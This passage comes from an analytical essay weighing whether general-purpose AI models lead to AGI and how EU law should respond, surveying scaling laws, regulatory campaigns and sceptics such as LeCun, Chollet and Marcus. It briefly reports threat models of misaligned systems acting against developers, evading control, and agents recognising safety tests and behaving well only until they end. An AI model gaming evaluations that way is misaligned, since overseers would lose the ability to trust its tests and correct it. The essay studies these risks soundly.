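L is the loss, which measures how badly the model predicts text. It is the average negative natural logarithm of the probability that the model gave to each token that actually came next. N is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens. E is the loss that no model can eliminate, because text is partly unpredictable. The other two terms are power laws, so each tenfold increase in N or D divides the corresponding term by the same factor. Hoffmann's group estimated E at 1.69, A at 406.4, B at 410.7, α at 0.34 and β at 0.28. With these values, each tenfold increase in parameters divides the second term by about 2.2, and each tenfold increase in training tokens divides the third by about 1.9.

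The table applies these values to a model with 70 billion parameters and to another that is ten times larger and trained on ten times as much text. The last column converts the loss into the probability each model typically gives to the correct next token.

| Parameters | Training tokens | Compute (FLOP) | Predicted loss | Typical probability of the correct token |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70 billion | 15 trillion | 6.3 × 10^24 | 1.86 | 15.6% |
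| 700 billion | 150 trillion | 6.3 × 10^26 | 1.77 | 17.0% |
| no limit | no limit | no limit | 1.69 | 18.5% |

A hundredfold increase in compute removes about half of the avoidable loss. Hoffmann's values fit one family of models and one kind of text, so the example shows the shape of the curve and is not a forecast for any real model. The usual argument for why such a small improvement, 1.4 percentage points, matters is that models learn spelling and grammar early, so later gains have to come from knowledge and reasoning, which are what people care about.

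The scaling law doesn't show this, because it predicts loss, not skills. As evidence of a link to skills, Shah and colleagues cite studies which found that compute predicts a model's average score across many benchmarks fairly well, and that models with lower loss tend to do better on reasoning tests. These are observed patterns and could stop holding. The curve also has no point that corresponds to human ability. This fits the view that progress won't stop at the human level, but it also means that we can't tell from the law alone how much compute an AGI would need, or whether any amount would be enough.

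Shah and colleagues cite estimates that the compute used for the largest training runs has increased about fourfold a year since 2010. Better algorithms have meanwhile halved the compute needed for a given level of performance about every eight months. Together, the two trends are equivalent to compute growing roughly elevenfold a year, or a hundredfold every two years. Shah and colleagues also rely on an analysis of whether a training run of 2 × 10^29 FLOP would be feasible by 2030. That is 10,000 times the compute used for GPT-4 and 20,000 times the EU's threshold for systemic risk. Such a run would cost hundreds of billions of dollars, but the analysis concluded that none of the constraints it examined (electricity, chips, data and the time signals take to pass through a network) was likely to prevent it.

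The third step turns the predictor into an agent, a system that takes actions as well as answering questions. Anderljung and colleagues compare a model to a carpenter, whose abilities depend partly on her tools. A model with a calculator and a search engine can do more than the same model without them, and developers have trained some models to operate an ordinary mouse and keyboard. Models can also gain skill through reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts a task many times and its developer's software strengthens whatever led to success. The model is then no longer limited to what people have written down. DeepMind's Go programs are the standard counterexample to the worry that a system trained to imitate human text can't surpass the people who wrote it. The first to beat the best players had learned partly from human games, and a later version did it purely by playing against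 itself. However, most work lacks the clear measure of success that Go has in winning.

Experts at a workshop agreed that systems combining foundation models with reinforcement learning would reach an important milestone towards AGI when they began to interact directly with the world, for example through the internet (workshop notes, OECD, 2023). Companies now sell such agents, but the agents' memory is less developed. Hendrycks and colleagues gave GPT-5 a score of zero for storing new long-term memories. An agent can save notes to a file and read them later, but that is not obviously the same as learning a job.

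In the last step, the models help to build their successors. Shah and colleagues think it plausible that AI systems will automate enough research to start a feedback loop, in which better systems produce still better systems at an accelerating rate. They expect the models to do the kind of work that human researchers do, rather than edit their own parameters, beginning with tasks such as implementing experiments and preparing datasets. If this happened, progress would no longer depend on the number of human researchers, and estimates based on past rates would understate its speed.

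Shah and colleagues conclude that powerful AI could plausibly arrive by 2030, though they are very uncertain, and they see no fundamental obstacle that would limit AI to human-level abilities. They call the claim that compute, data and algorithms drove past progress "strongly supported", but find only "reasonable support" for the claim that further increases will keep producing meaningful gains. They also allow that a new approach could replace the current one, which would make many of their own safety plans inappropriate. This ranking of the evidence seems about right to me, and critics of this route to AGI also concentrate on the claims about future progress.

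People who say that these models "lead to" AGI can mean different things. The strongest claim is that a larger version of the same model would be an AGI. Shah and colleagues count tools and agent software as part of the current approach, so for them the model may be only one component of an AGI. The weakest claim is that today's models would do much of the research needed to build an AGI, which could have an entirely new design. An objection to language models themselves, such as that they can never plan properly, weakens the first claim but has little bearing on the last.

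Developers also say that AGI is their aim. Shah and colleagues describe their paper as an outline of Google DeepMind's "approach to building AGI that avoids severe harm", and OpenAI has had a definition of AGI in its charter since 2018. These statements are weak evidence that general-purpose models will lead to AGI, since companies that need investors have reason to sound confident. They are a better reason for legislators to plan for the possibility, because a company spending billions of dollars to reach AGI has little ground to object that AGI is too fanciful for the law to consider.

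### The claim that AGI has already arrived

Some researchers think AGI is already here, so the question of what will lead to it is out of date. Sébastien Bubeck and colleagues at Microsoft, which had invested heavily in OpenAI, made an early version of this claim in March 2023. *Sparks of Artificial General Intelligence* describes their experiments with an early version of OpenAI's GPT-4. Among other things, they asked it to draw a unicorn in a programming language meant for technical diagrams and to prove in rhyme that there are infinitely many prime numbers. They concluded that the model could reasonably be viewed as an early, still incomplete AGI. They admitted that their approach was subjective and informal. Outsiders also couldn't repeat the tests on the same version of the model.

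Agüera y Arcas and Norvig went further that October and called the year's best language models AGI. They compared the models to ENIAC, a 1945 machine that was slow and awkward but was still a general-purpose electronic computer. Later computers improved on ENIAC without being a different kind of thing.

The most recent prominent version is a comment in the journal *Nature* by Chen, Belkin and colleagues (2026), in *Does AI already have human-level intelligence?* Erika Johnson's account of it for the University of California sets out the reasoning. Chen and colleagues, who work in philosophy, machine learning, linguistics and cognitive science, begin by removing requirements that no individual person meets. Nobody is free of error or competent in every field. Nor does general intelligence require a body, they argue, since Stephen Hawking's physical limitations did not make him less intelligent.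 They then judge the models as people judge each other, by increasingly demanding evidence:

- The first tier is basic literacy and adequate conversation, roughly what a Turing test checks.
- The second is expert performance, including gold medals at olympiads and PhD-level problems in several fields.
- The third is revolutionary scientific discovery, which few humans ever achieve.

They hold that leading models have reached the first two tiers. Johnson reports that in a separate Turing test at the same university, judges took GPT-4.5 for the human 73 per cent of the time, more often than they picked the actual humans.

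The argument works against anyone who demands perfection of a machine, but less well against someone who asks what the test results mean. When a person wins an olympiad medal, we infer a good deal about what else they can do, because we know how human abilities tend to go together. A language model acquired its abilities differently, so we can infer less from the same medal. On Hendrycks and colleagues' tests, GPT-5 had strengths and gaps that would be bizarre in a person. Chen and colleagues don't think intelligence has to follow the human pattern. They may be right, but if so, human tests can't be relied on to detect it.

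For the law, how AGI is defined matters more than whether a model qualifies. If AGI means what Chen and colleagues mean, millions of people already use it, and it has not caused a catastrophe. A campaigner can't then use their definition to show that AGI is close and a much more demanding one to show that it is catastrophic. Shah and colleagues avoid this problem by planning throughout for one level, "Exceptional AGI", which is level 4 on Morris and colleagues' grid (the 99th percentile of skilled adults).

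### The legal argument in five lines

With AGI understood in some such demanding sense, the legal argument runs as follows.

1. General-purpose AI models may lead to AGI.
2. AGI could cause harm that nobody can reverse.
3. Rules tied to an intended purpose cannot deal with that harm.
4. Law takes years to make, and AGI could arrive sooner than a law that waits for it.
5. Lawmakers should therefore cover general-purpose models now.

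Because the first premise is qualified by "may", the technical argument doesn't have to be conclusive, but it does have to be about the right models. Campaigners have not always taken seriously the objection that breadth of use doesn't imply a path to AGI. Spreadsheets are useful in every sector of the economy, and nobody expects them to become intelligent. Uuk, Gutierrez and Tamkin (2023), in *Operationalising the Definition of General Purpose AI Systems*, distinguish general-purpose systems from those with a fixed purpose, but this distinction is about tasks and doesn't by itself show where a technology is heading. Even the link between generality and danger is uncertain. *Paradigms of Artificial General Intelligence and Their Associated Risks*, a project description from Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk, treats it as an open question whether more general systems bring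 higher risks than specialised ones.

The campaigner's best answer is that the argument rests on how models acquire their breadth, with training on broad data yielding new skills that improve with scale, and not just on breadth itself. That answer works, but it supports rules only for the largest and most capable models, where new abilities are likely to appear first. It doesn't support rules for every model above 10^23 FLOP, since hardly anyone thinks that another model of GPT-3's size would bring AGI nearer. It gives even less support to the definition that the Future of Life Institute itself proposed in March 2022, which gave image and speech recognition as examples. A good case for the AI Act's lower tier, if there is one, needs a different argument.

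For the second premise, Shah and colleagues describe four sources of harm. People may misuse a system, for example to attack critical infrastructure. A misaligned system may knowingly act against its developer's intent. A system may make a mistake, such as overloading a power line without knowing that the line needed maintenance. And harm may come from the way many people, companies and AI systems interact, even if none is at fault. Shah and colleagues expect mistakes to cause far fewer disasters than misuse or misalignment, because ordinary testing works when nobody is trying to defeat it.

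Irreversible harm rules out the usual way of making safety law, which is to wait for accidents and learn from them. But precautions taken early, on little evidence, are more likely to be useless or even counterproductive. Shah and colleagues call this problem the "evidence dilemma", a term they take from the International AI Safety Report. As a compromise, they propose preparing now for risks that foreseeable improvements could bring, and leaving more speculative risks until there is more evidence. A legislator who followed this approach would cover models that might soon help to make weapons or evade control, but would not yet write rules for a superintelligence.

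The third premise has the most support. Anderljung and colleagues explain that rules for safety-critical sectors work by regulating users who are few and easy to identify, such as hospitals or banks. A dangerous ability in a widely available model can reach anyone, including criminals who will not declare their purpose. A developer who doesn't know that the ability exists also can't include it in a statement of the model's intended purpose.

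Opponents have compared general-purpose AI to a hammer, whose manufacturer can't stop people from hitting each other with it. The Future of Life Institute's *Protect the EU AI Act* replies that gun-rights advocates reason the same way, and that restrictions on making and distributing a technology can reduce the harm it does, whoever uses it. It adds that developers choose the training data and basic design, and that companies further down the supply chain can't undo those choices. This is a good reply, but it doesn't depend on whether these models lead to AGI, and it would be just as good if AI progress stopped tomorrow.

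The history of the AI Act supports the fourth premise. The Commission proposed the law in April 2021 and could first fine the provider of a general-purpose model in August 2026, five years and four months later. If it proposed a new law in December 2026 and the process took as long, fines would begin in April 2032, two years after the date by which Shah and colleagues find powerful AI plausible. However, the premise shows only that the basic powers should exist in advance, and one of them, the Commission's power to adjust the compute threshold, already exists.

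Even if all four premises are true, the conclusion that these models must be "covered" leaves open how strict the law should be. Either a duty to file documents or a ban would satisfy it.

### What the campaigners asked for

The Future of Life Institute has asked for more over time. In its *FLI Position Paper on the EU AI Act* (2021), written fifteen months before ChatGPT's release, the institute predicted that "future AI systems will be even more generalised than GPT-3". It therefore asked for a risk assessment of all of a system's intended uses and foreseeable misuses, whereas the Commission had considered only stated purposes. The institute was evidently thinking about AGI too, since its *FLI Position Paper on the OECD Survey to classify AI systems* (2022) tried out the OECD's classification scheme on GPT-3 and on a hypothetical open-source AGI.

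In March 2022 the institute made more concrete proposals. Providers of general-purpose systems would have to meet the high-risk requirements on accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity in full, and the other high-risk requirements as far as possible. They would register their systems in an EU database and keep checking for new risks. An independent body would have to approve a system before it could be sold. The institute argued that software spreads into new uses much faster than the EU can pass laws, so the law should cover these systems by default. In the same month Max Tegmark, the physicist who co-founded the institute, appeared before the European Parliament. He answered with a clear no when asked whether the draft was future-proof, according to Science|Business' *EU Artificial Intelligence Act not futureproof, experts warn MEPs*.

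Brakel and Uuk (2023), in *FLI Position Paper*, wrote for the institute during the final negotiations, and they came closest to making the argument from AGI explicitly. They reported that Anthropic and OpenAI regarded their models as a "crucial step" towards AI that equals or surpasses human intelligence, and that both companies accepted the need for independent audits before release. They wanted the law to cover systems that act and plan, and not only those that generate text. Their main demands were:

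- Accredited outside auditors should certify each model before release, after testing it for dangerous capabilities and possible use in weapons.
- Providers should check who their customers are and what they do with the model, much as banks do.
- Providers should not escape their duties by excluding high-risk uses in the instructions, as the Council's text allowed.
- A European AI Office should oversee the rules, and developers should tell it about their release plans.
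- The rules should be in the Act itself and not in later implementing acts.

The institute got much of what it asked for. The Act covers the models directly, the exclusion clause has gone and the AI Office exists. But providers of the most capable models mainly assess the risks themselves, and no outside body has to certify a model before its release, which was the most important demand for anyone concerned about AGI. The institute's more recent proposals go much further. Its Statement on Superintelligence of October 2025 called for a ban on developing AI that far surpasses people until there is broad scientific agreement that it can be done safely and strong public support.

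Anderljung and colleagues made similar demands without relying on AGI. Several of them worked at OpenAI, Google DeepMind or Microsoft, though not every author endorsed every claim. They wanted expert bodies to set safety standards, developers to register and report what they were building, and a public authority to enforce the standards, possibly by licensing the release of models or even their development. The standards would require tests for dangerous capabilities, scrutiny by outside experts, a fixed procedure for using the results to decide on release, and monitoring after release. Their category, "frontier AI", was deliberately narrower than general-purpose AI. It included only highly capable foundation models that *could* have abilities dangerous enough to threaten public safety, and they suggested 10^26 FLOP as an initial threshold for identifying them. California and New York later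 adopted the same figure.

In 2024 a group that included Yoshua Bengio, Stuart Russell and the psychologist Daniel Kahneman made a comparable case in the journal *Science*. They pointed out that GPT-2 could not reliably count to ten in 2019, and that such systems were writing software four years later. They warned of an irreversible loss of human control over autonomous systems. They thought governments should be ready to license the development of exceptionally capable future systems, and to halt it if worrying abilities appeared.

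Michael Cohen and colleagues, also in *Science* that year, focused on agents that use reinforcement learning to plan over long periods. They argued that safety tests of a sufficiently capable agent of this kind can't be trusted, because the agent may recognise the test and behave well until it ends. So they proposed that governments control the resources needed to build such agents and forbid developers to build them. This proposal fits its reason more closely than the others do, because it targets agents that plan over long periods, and the danger comes from that planning. It would not cover a chatbot that only translates documents, however general its training.

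### Acting without knowing

None of these campaigners claims to know that AGI will come by this route. They think that the chance is high enough to act on, which is an argument about expected costs. In symbols, a rule is worth having if

p × H × s > C

where p is the chance that these models lead to AGI, H is the harm to expect if they do and there is no rule, s is the share of that harm which the rule would prevent, and C is the cost of the rule.

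Suppose, using numbers invented for illustration, that p is 5 per cent, H is €2 trillion, s is 1 per cent and C is €400 million. The expected benefit is 0.05 × €2 trillion × 0.01, or €1 billion, so the rule is worth its cost. With the other numbers unchanged, this holds as long as p is above 2 per cent, so a person can think that these models will almost certainly not lead to AGI and still support the rule. But if the rule prevented only 0.2 per cent of the harm, the expected benefit would be €200 million, which is less than the rule's cost.

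The formula can justify almost anything, because nobody knows the inputs. If H were a thousand times larger, as it might be if AGI could kill everyone, a chance of one in 50,000 would be enough to justify the same rule. With a large enough H, any rule is justified, however large C is. An opponent can likewise say that AGI would cure most diseases, count every year of delay as part of C, and reject every rule that might slow AGI down.

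The formula is more useful for comparing rules than for proving that a rule is needed. Two rules aimed at the same danger share the same p and H, so these cancel when we compare their ratios of benefit to cost, leaving how much of the harm each rule would prevent relative to its cost. That is still hard to estimate, but it is a question about the rule rather than the future of intelligence. One can ask whether outside auditors would find dangerous abilities that a company's own staff had missed, or whether a developer would move elsewhere. If the careless developers moved and the careful ones stayed, s could even be negative.

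A rule's low cost isn't enough to justify it either. Keeping technical documentation costs little for a company that spends billions on a model, but a file describing the training data would do almost nothing to stop an AGI from escaping control. Audits before release and powers to halt training would plausibly prevent more of the harm, but they would also cost the most if the models turn out not to lead to AGI. The argument from uncertainty therefore depends more on p for the strict rules that campaigners want than for the mild ones that would hardly help.

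## The case that general-purpose models are not on the route to AGI

People who doubt that general-purpose models will lead to AGI have different reasons. Some think the models learn from the wrong material, others think they learn too slowly or stop learning too early, and one group claims to have proved that learning human-like intelligence from data is computationally intractable. Many of the best-known doubters still expect machines to match people eventually, by some other method.

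### Predicting words and predicting the world

Yann LeCun shared the 2018 Turing Award, computing's highest honour, for his work on neural networks. After twelve years as Meta's chief AI scientist, he left to found AMI Labs, which is working on an alternative to language models and has reportedly raised $1 billion (Dina, 2026, *A toddler beats ChatGPT*). LeCun therefore has a financial interest in his opinion, but he already held it while he worked at Meta, which was building language models.

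LeCun argues that an intelligent system needs a world model, something inside it that predicts what will happen next and how its own actions would change that. Such a system can plan by predicting the results of several courses of action and choosing the best. A language model learns to predict text, which leaves out most of how the world works. At Sciences Po in Paris in September 2026, he said that language models were not a viable path to human-like intelligence, as Alliancy's *les LLM ne mèneront pas vers une intelligence humaine* (2026) reports. His alternative is the Joint-Embedding Predictive Architecture (JEPA). When a JEPA model is given part of a video, it predicts an abstract summary of the missing part instead of every pixel. It can then ignore details that nobody could predict, such as how each leaf on a tree will move.

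LeCun's favourite evidence is how quickly people learn physical skills. He said in Seoul in October 2026 that any teenager can learn to drive with some hours of practice, yet no company has built a car that can drive itself everywhere. IT之家's *“AI教父”杨立昆：下一代AI须理解现实世界* (2026) quotes his conclusion that machines handle language more easily than the real world. Kiến Thức's *“Bố già AI” bác bỏ khả năng AI thông minh ngang con người* sets out his comparison of a chatbot's training data with a small child's experience. A typical large model trains on about 20 trillion tokens, or 60 terabytes at three bytes each. A four-year-old has been awake for about 16,000 hours, which comes to 115 terabytes if the eyes send the brain 2 megabytes a second.

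However, bytes are a poor measure of how much there is to learn. Most of what a child sees in one second is the same as in the second before, whereas people usually write to tell each other something new. Children born blind also grow up intelligent without any of that visual data, though they can touch things and move about. *Future of AI Research* (2025), a panel report published by the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), a scientific society, maintains in its chapter on robots and other embodied systems that no system can learn to act just by observing text or video. If so, the child's advantage lies less in the 115 terabytes than in being able to push things and see what happens. The chapter adds that a body is not strictly necessary for learning about cause and effect.

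A better reply to LeCun is that predicting text can produce a world model as a by-product. In 2022 Kenneth Li and colleagues trained a small language model only on lists of moves from the board game Othello. The researchers could read the positions of the pieces from the model's internal activity, and when they altered that activity to change a piece, its predicted moves changed to match. But in 2024 Keyon Vafa and colleagues found that a model trained on taxi routes in Manhattan gave almost perfect directions, but its implied map of the city was full of impossible streets. It did much worse when it had to plan around detours. So a text predictor can acquire a world model, but accurate predictions don't prove that its world model is sound.

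In a 2026 speech at the United Nations, transcribed in *On the importance of Open Source AI* (Belshaw, 2026), LeCun said that language models store and repeat knowledge but aren't very smart, though he conceded two exceptions. In coding and mathematics they "can invent new things a little bit", because much of the reasoning happens in the language itself and a computer can check whether a program or proof is right. He thinks AI systems can hardly improve themselves in any other domain.

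These two exceptions matter because the weakest meaning of "lead to AGI" was that today's models would do much of the research needed to build it, and AI research consists largely of writing code, running it and measuring the result. Even if LeCun is right that no language model will ever be an AGI, language models could still shorten the search for his alternative. He expects human-level intelligence to take much longer than two or three years.

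### Errors that compound

LeCun's other well-known argument is mathematical. A language model is autoregressive, meaning that it produces one token at a time and treats each token it has produced as part of the text to continue. Suppose that each token has a probability e of taking the answer "outside of the set of correct answers", as a slide from LeCun (2024) puts it. The chance that an answer of n tokens is correct is then:

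P(correct) = (1 − e)^n

If the error rate is 1 per cent per step, the chance of completing 100 steps without an error is 0.99^100, or about 37 per cent. For 1,000 steps it is about one in 23,000. LeCun concludes on the slide that autoregressive language models are "doomed" and that nobody can fix the problem without a major redesign. He repeated this at New York University in September 2025, according to PPC Land's *LeCun calls auto-regressive LLMs doomed at NYU seminar*.

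| Error rate per step | 100 steps | 1,000 steps | 10,000 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 37% | 0.004% | practically zero |
| 0.1% | 90% | 37% | 0.005% |
| 0.01% | 99% | 90% | 37% |

The formula assumes that errors are independent and equally likely at every step. LeCun himself called independence a strong assumption in a 2024 interview, as Sawtell-Rickson (2025), in *Autoregressive Errors are Independent?*, notes. *Beyond Exponential Decay* (2025) disputes the equal likelihood as well. Its argument is that a few key tokens carry most of the risk, such as the choice of method in a proof, while the rest are nearly automatic. With k key tokens the formula becomes:

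P(correct) ≈ (1 − e_key)^k × (1 − e_non)^(n−k)

Suppose that a 100-token answer has five key tokens, each with a 1 per cent chance of being wrong, and that every other token has a 0.01 per cent chance. The whole answer then has a 94 per cent chance of being correct, compared with 37 per cent if every token had a 1 per cent error rate. But if 5 per cent of the tokens in a 10,000-token answer are key, the chance falls to about 0.25 per cent. This reply works for long answers only if the number of key decisions grows much more slowly than the text.

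A more serious difficulty for LeCun's argument is that a model can write a wrong line, notice it and write a better one. If e in his formula means the chance of a mistake that no later text could put right, the formula accounts for correction, but e may be far smaller than the rate of visible mistakes, and we can't work out how small from the formula. If e means the chance of any mistake at all, the formula is wrong, because some wrong steps still lead to a right answer.

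*Limits of Reliability and Scaling in Language Models* (2026) states the argument more rigorously but relies on the same premise. It assumes "monotonicity", under which adding tokens never brings the model's output closer to the correct one, so later tokens can't undo an error. That assumption is fair for a text that a reader will compare word for word with a reference, but much less fair for a model that works on a draft before it answers, or an agent that runs its program, reads the error message and tries again.

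Models do not reliably correct themselves, though. Petrova and Vejsiu (2026), in *Spectral Origins of the Self-Correction Blind Spot in Autoregressive Generation*, build a theory around an earlier finding that models readily fix an error when told it came from someone else but miss the same error in their own output. Their mathematics is new, and others need to check it. In the earlier work, adding the word "Wait" removed 89.3 per cent of the blind spot. If a single word has that effect, the models mostly have the ability to find their errors but fail to use it. Training could plausibly change that without the major redesign that LeCun thinks necessary.

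If a system with an error rate of 1 per cent catches nine in ten of its errors, the rate falls to 0.1 per cent. The table shows that the system can then work ten times as long with the same chance of success. Compounding errors are an obstacle to long tasks, but the formula sets no permanent limit on their length.

### Skill and the ability to acquire it

François Chollet, the engineer who created the programming library Keras, thinks that AI researchers measure the wrong thing. In *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019) he defined intelligence as efficiency in acquiring new skills. For any one task, his definition comes down roughly to this:

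intelligence ≈ difficulty of generalising ÷ (prior knowledge + experience)

The numerator in Chollet's measure is larger when a task differs more from anything the system has met. The denominator counts what the system was given at the start and how much it then had to practise. DeepMind's AlphaZero played 44 million games against itself to master chess. If a grandmaster has played 50,000 games, a generous guess, AlphaZero needed almost 900 times as much experience. It plays better than any grandmaster, but by Chollet's measure its skill is weak evidence of intelligence.

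Developers can give a model many skills through data and training, and a model with enough skills looks intelligent as long as the tests resemble its training material. Chollet devised the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus (ARC) to prevent this. Each puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids, and the solver has to work out the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second, then apply it to a new grid. The puzzles require only basic ideas such as objects, counting and symmetry. Bouchard (2025) uses similar reasoning in *AI won't achieve general intelligence through scaling* to argue that current systems learn extremely slowly, that scaling won't change this, and that the chance of AGI before the end of 2032 is therefore well below one in a thousand.

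Chollet's opponents can accept his definition and dispute how it applies to language models. A newborn also starts with a great deal that it didn't learn but inherited from hundreds of millions of years of evolution. If we treat a model's initial training as the counterpart of evolution, we should judge its learning by what it does afterwards. A trained model can often pick up an invented word or an unfamiliar file format from two or three examples in its instructions. Chollet's formula counts prior knowledge against a system, whatever the source, but nobody knows how to measure evolution and a trillion words of text on the same scale. Models' scores on ARC have also risen steeply since 2024.

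Another answer to Chollet's objection is that learning efficiency may not matter much. An employer who wants a contract checked does not care how many contracts the model was trained on, and a cyberattack does the same damage however many examples the model learned from. Morris and colleagues' grid also rates systems mainly by performance, though learning a new skill is one of the tasks it includes. Chollet's objection is strongest for work that has no precedent, such as founding a new branch of science, and weakest for the familiar tasks that fill most people's working days. A model could therefore meet OpenAI's definition of AGI, which is about economically valuable work, but fall well short of Chollet's.

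### Reliability and abstraction

The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus has argued for years that neural networks do well on cases like those in their training data and fail unpredictably outside them. Bigger models fail less often, but nobody can predict where they will fail. Marcus wants to combine neural networks with symbolic AI, in which programs follow explicit rules, because a rule for adding numbers works as well on long numbers as on short ones. Many researchers agree that symbolic methods are needed. In AAAI's survey, 61.8 per cent of those who answered the questions about reasoning thought that at least half the techniques needed for human-level reasoning would have to be symbolic.

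In 2024 Melanie Mitchell, a computer scientist at the Santa Fe Institute, and Martha Lewis tested OpenAI's models on abstraction, the ability to recognise the same pattern in different material. They used letter puzzles such as "if abcd changes to abce, what does ijkl change to?" The models did well with the ordinary alphabet, but their accuracy, unlike people's, fell sharply with a shuffled one, even though they were shown the new order. Taylor Webb and colleagues, who had earlier argued that the models could reason by analogy, replied that the models grasped the analogy but had trouble counting along an unfamiliar sequence. When GPT-4 could write and run code to do the counting, it solved the shuffled puzzles about as well as people did.

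A similar dispute broke out in June 2025 over *The Illusion of Thinking* (2025), an Apple study by Parshin Shojaee and colleagues. It tested reasoning models, which write out a long chain of working before they answer. To avoid questions whose answers the models might already have seen, the researchers used four puzzles whose difficulty they could increase one step at a time. In the best known, the Tower of Hanoi, the player moves a stack of disks from one of three pegs to another, one disk at a time, without placing a larger disk on a smaller one. A stack of n disks takes at least 2^n − 1 moves. The other puzzles involved jumping checkers, stacking blocks and ferrying groups across a river. Software checked every move.

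Shojaee and colleagues compared reasoning models with ordinary versions of the same models. On easy puzzles the ordinary versions did as well or better, and used fewer tokens. On medium puzzles the reasoning models did better. On the hardest, the accuracy of both fell to zero. The reasoning models wrote out less reasoning as they approached that point, though they had tokens left. Giving them the correct procedure for the Tower of Hanoi hardly helped. *The Annual AI Governance Report 2025* (2025), from the ITU, the United Nations agency for telecommunications, cites the study as evidence against the claim that such models show "sparks" of general intelligence.

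The best-known rebuttal is *Comment on The Illusion of Thinking* (2025), which Alex Lawsen wrote largely with Anthropic's Claude Opus. It objects that the models sometimes stopped because a full list of moves would have been too long, that some of the river puzzles have no solution, and that the number of moves in a solution is a poor guide to its difficulty. When Lawsen asked for a short program to print the moves, rather than the moves themselves, models succeeded with 15 disks. He later said that he had meant the comment as a joke and that it contained mistakes, but the objection about impossible puzzles is sound. Length is a good explanation for the failures at 15 disks, which take 32,767 moves, but a poor one for those at ten disks, where 1,023 moves at about ten tokens each would have fitted easily within the models' 64,000-token limit.

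LeCun's formula could also explain the collapse. A model that gets each move right 99 per cent of the time will solve the puzzle with three disks (7 moves) in 93 per cent of attempts, with seven disks (127 moves) in 28 per cent, and with ten disks in 0.003 per cent. Accuracy falls almost to zero even though the model is just as good at each move. A person working without pencil and paper would do no better. So the collapse alone doesn't show that the models have stopped reasoning.

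The river-crossing results are harder to explain away. One model solved the Tower of Hanoi with five disks, which takes 31 moves, nearly every time, yet failed a solvable river crossing that takes only 11. Shojaee and colleagues suspect that the web contains few worked examples of the larger river puzzles. Lawsen's point about difficulty may also explain the gap, since each move in the Tower of Hanoi follows from a simple rule, whereas a river crossing requires search.

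Marcus welcomed the study. He answered the comparison with people by noting that conventional software has solved the Tower of Hanoi for decades, and he expects an AGI to be at least as dependable as ordinary software. His opponents can reply that a model that writes that software is just as dependable. The two sides are then close to agreement about the technology, because a neural network that hands exact work to a program is a kind of hybrid. Marcus can call this a concession to symbolic AI, while Shah and colleagues can see it as progress within the current approach, which they define to include tools.

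### A proof that learning human-like intelligence is intractable

Van Rooij, Guest and colleagues make the boldest claim. In *Reclaiming AI as a Theoretical Tool for Cognitive Science* (2024), they say they have proved that creating systems with human-like or human-level cognition is "intrinsically computationally intractable", meaning that the resources needed grow so fast with the size of the problem that no realistic amount of computing would be enough. They conclude that any AI systems built in the near future are "at best decoys".

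Their proof imagines an engineer with ideal conditions. She can draw as many examples as she likes from a distribution D, each consisting of a situation and what a person did in it. She has to find a program, no longer than some limit K, that behaves acceptably in new situations just slightly more often than chance:

Pr[A(s) ∈ B_s] ≥ |B_s| / |B| + ε(n)

Here A(s) is what the program does in situation s, B_s is the set of acceptable behaviours in that situation, B is the set of all possible behaviours, and n measures the size of the situations. If 10 out of 1,000 behaviours are acceptable, a random choice succeeds 1 per cent of the time, and the program has to beat that by a margin ε, which may shrink as n grows, but not too quickly. According to the theorem, even beating chance by this margin is intractable.

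The proof works by reduction, which means showing that anyone who could solve this problem could also solve another that is already known to be hard. In the other problem, someone receives examples that each pair a string of bits with a yes or a no, and is guaranteed that either a short program predicts every answer or no short program does noticeably better than tossing a coin. The task is to tell which, and that is extremely hard in general. But an engineer with a machine that could learn from any examples could feed it these and find out by checking whether the resulting program beat chance. So, unless some famously hard problems are actually easy, no such machine exists.

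Guerzhoy (2024), in *Barriers to Complexity-Theoretic Proofs that "AGI" Using Machine Learning is Impossible*, argues that the gap lies in the definition of D. In the informal argument, D is the distribution of human behaviour. In the proof, it can be any distribution from which a computer can draw samples efficiently, including ones unlike any human behaviour, such as the output of a cryptographic function designed to look random. The proof therefore shows that no method can learn everything, which computer scientists have known since the 1980s. But human behaviour is highly structured. For example, people who play chess follow its rules, and people who speak mostly follow grammar.

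Guerzhoy makes the same point by substitution. If we replace "human behaviour" with "labels for photographs", the mathematics doesn't change, and the proof then shows that no machine can learn to classify the photographs in ImageNet, a standard collection. Machines have done this well since 2012, partly because their inductive bias, a built-in preference for certain kinds of pattern, suited images. A summary in Neerlandistiek (2024) of a talk by van Rooij states that the theorem holds "without additional assumptions on the class of models", a condition that her paper's headline claim leaves out. Designing a learning system consists largely of making such assumptions.

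To repair the proof, somebody would have to describe human behaviour mathematically and show that it contains the hard cases. Guerzhoy does not claim that human behaviour is learnable. The theorem would also rule out more than most other sceptics want, because it applies to any system that learns from examples, not just language models. If it ruled out GPT-5's successors as a route to human-like intelligence, it would presumably rule out LeCun's systems too.

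Landgrebe and Smith (2026), in *Why machines will still not rule the world*, argue on different grounds that AGI is impossible. They regard people as complex systems whose behaviour no mathematical model can capture, living in "non-ergodic" environments, where past averages are no guide to the future. But a machine doesn't have to model a person to do a person's work. AlphaGo beat the best Go players without predicting their every move, and nobody needed an exact model of a bird to build an aeroplane. Landgrebe and Smith would have to show that coping with an open-ended world requires better models than the rough ones people use.

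### Learning on the job

A new employee learns the firm's habits, remembers corrections and is far better at the job after six months than in the first week. A language model's parameters normally stay fixed once its developer releases it, so by default it retains nothing from one conversation to the next. Richard Sutton, a founder of reinforcement learning and another Turing Award winner, considers this a fundamental mistake. He argued in a 2025 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that language models imitate what people would say, and have no goal of their own and no way to be surprised by what happens next. Animals learn from the results of their actions all their lives, and he thinks machines that did the same wouldn't need a separate training phase.

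Sutton's criticism carries extra weight because supporters of scaling often quote him. In a 2019 essay, "The Bitter Lesson", he argued that general methods that make use of more computing power beat methods built on human expertise. He doubts that language models are the perfect example many readers took them to be, because these models depend on a stock of human writing that will run out.

Andrej Karpathy, a founding member of OpenAI, told Patel a month later that AI agents lack continual learning, among other things, so you can't tell them something and expect them to remember it. He thought it would take about a decade to make them work properly. The Decoder's *Most AI researchers are skeptical about language models achieving AGI* reports that members of AAAI's panel also thought current systems cannot learn continuously, have trouble with long-term planning and have nothing like a person's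 memory of particular events.

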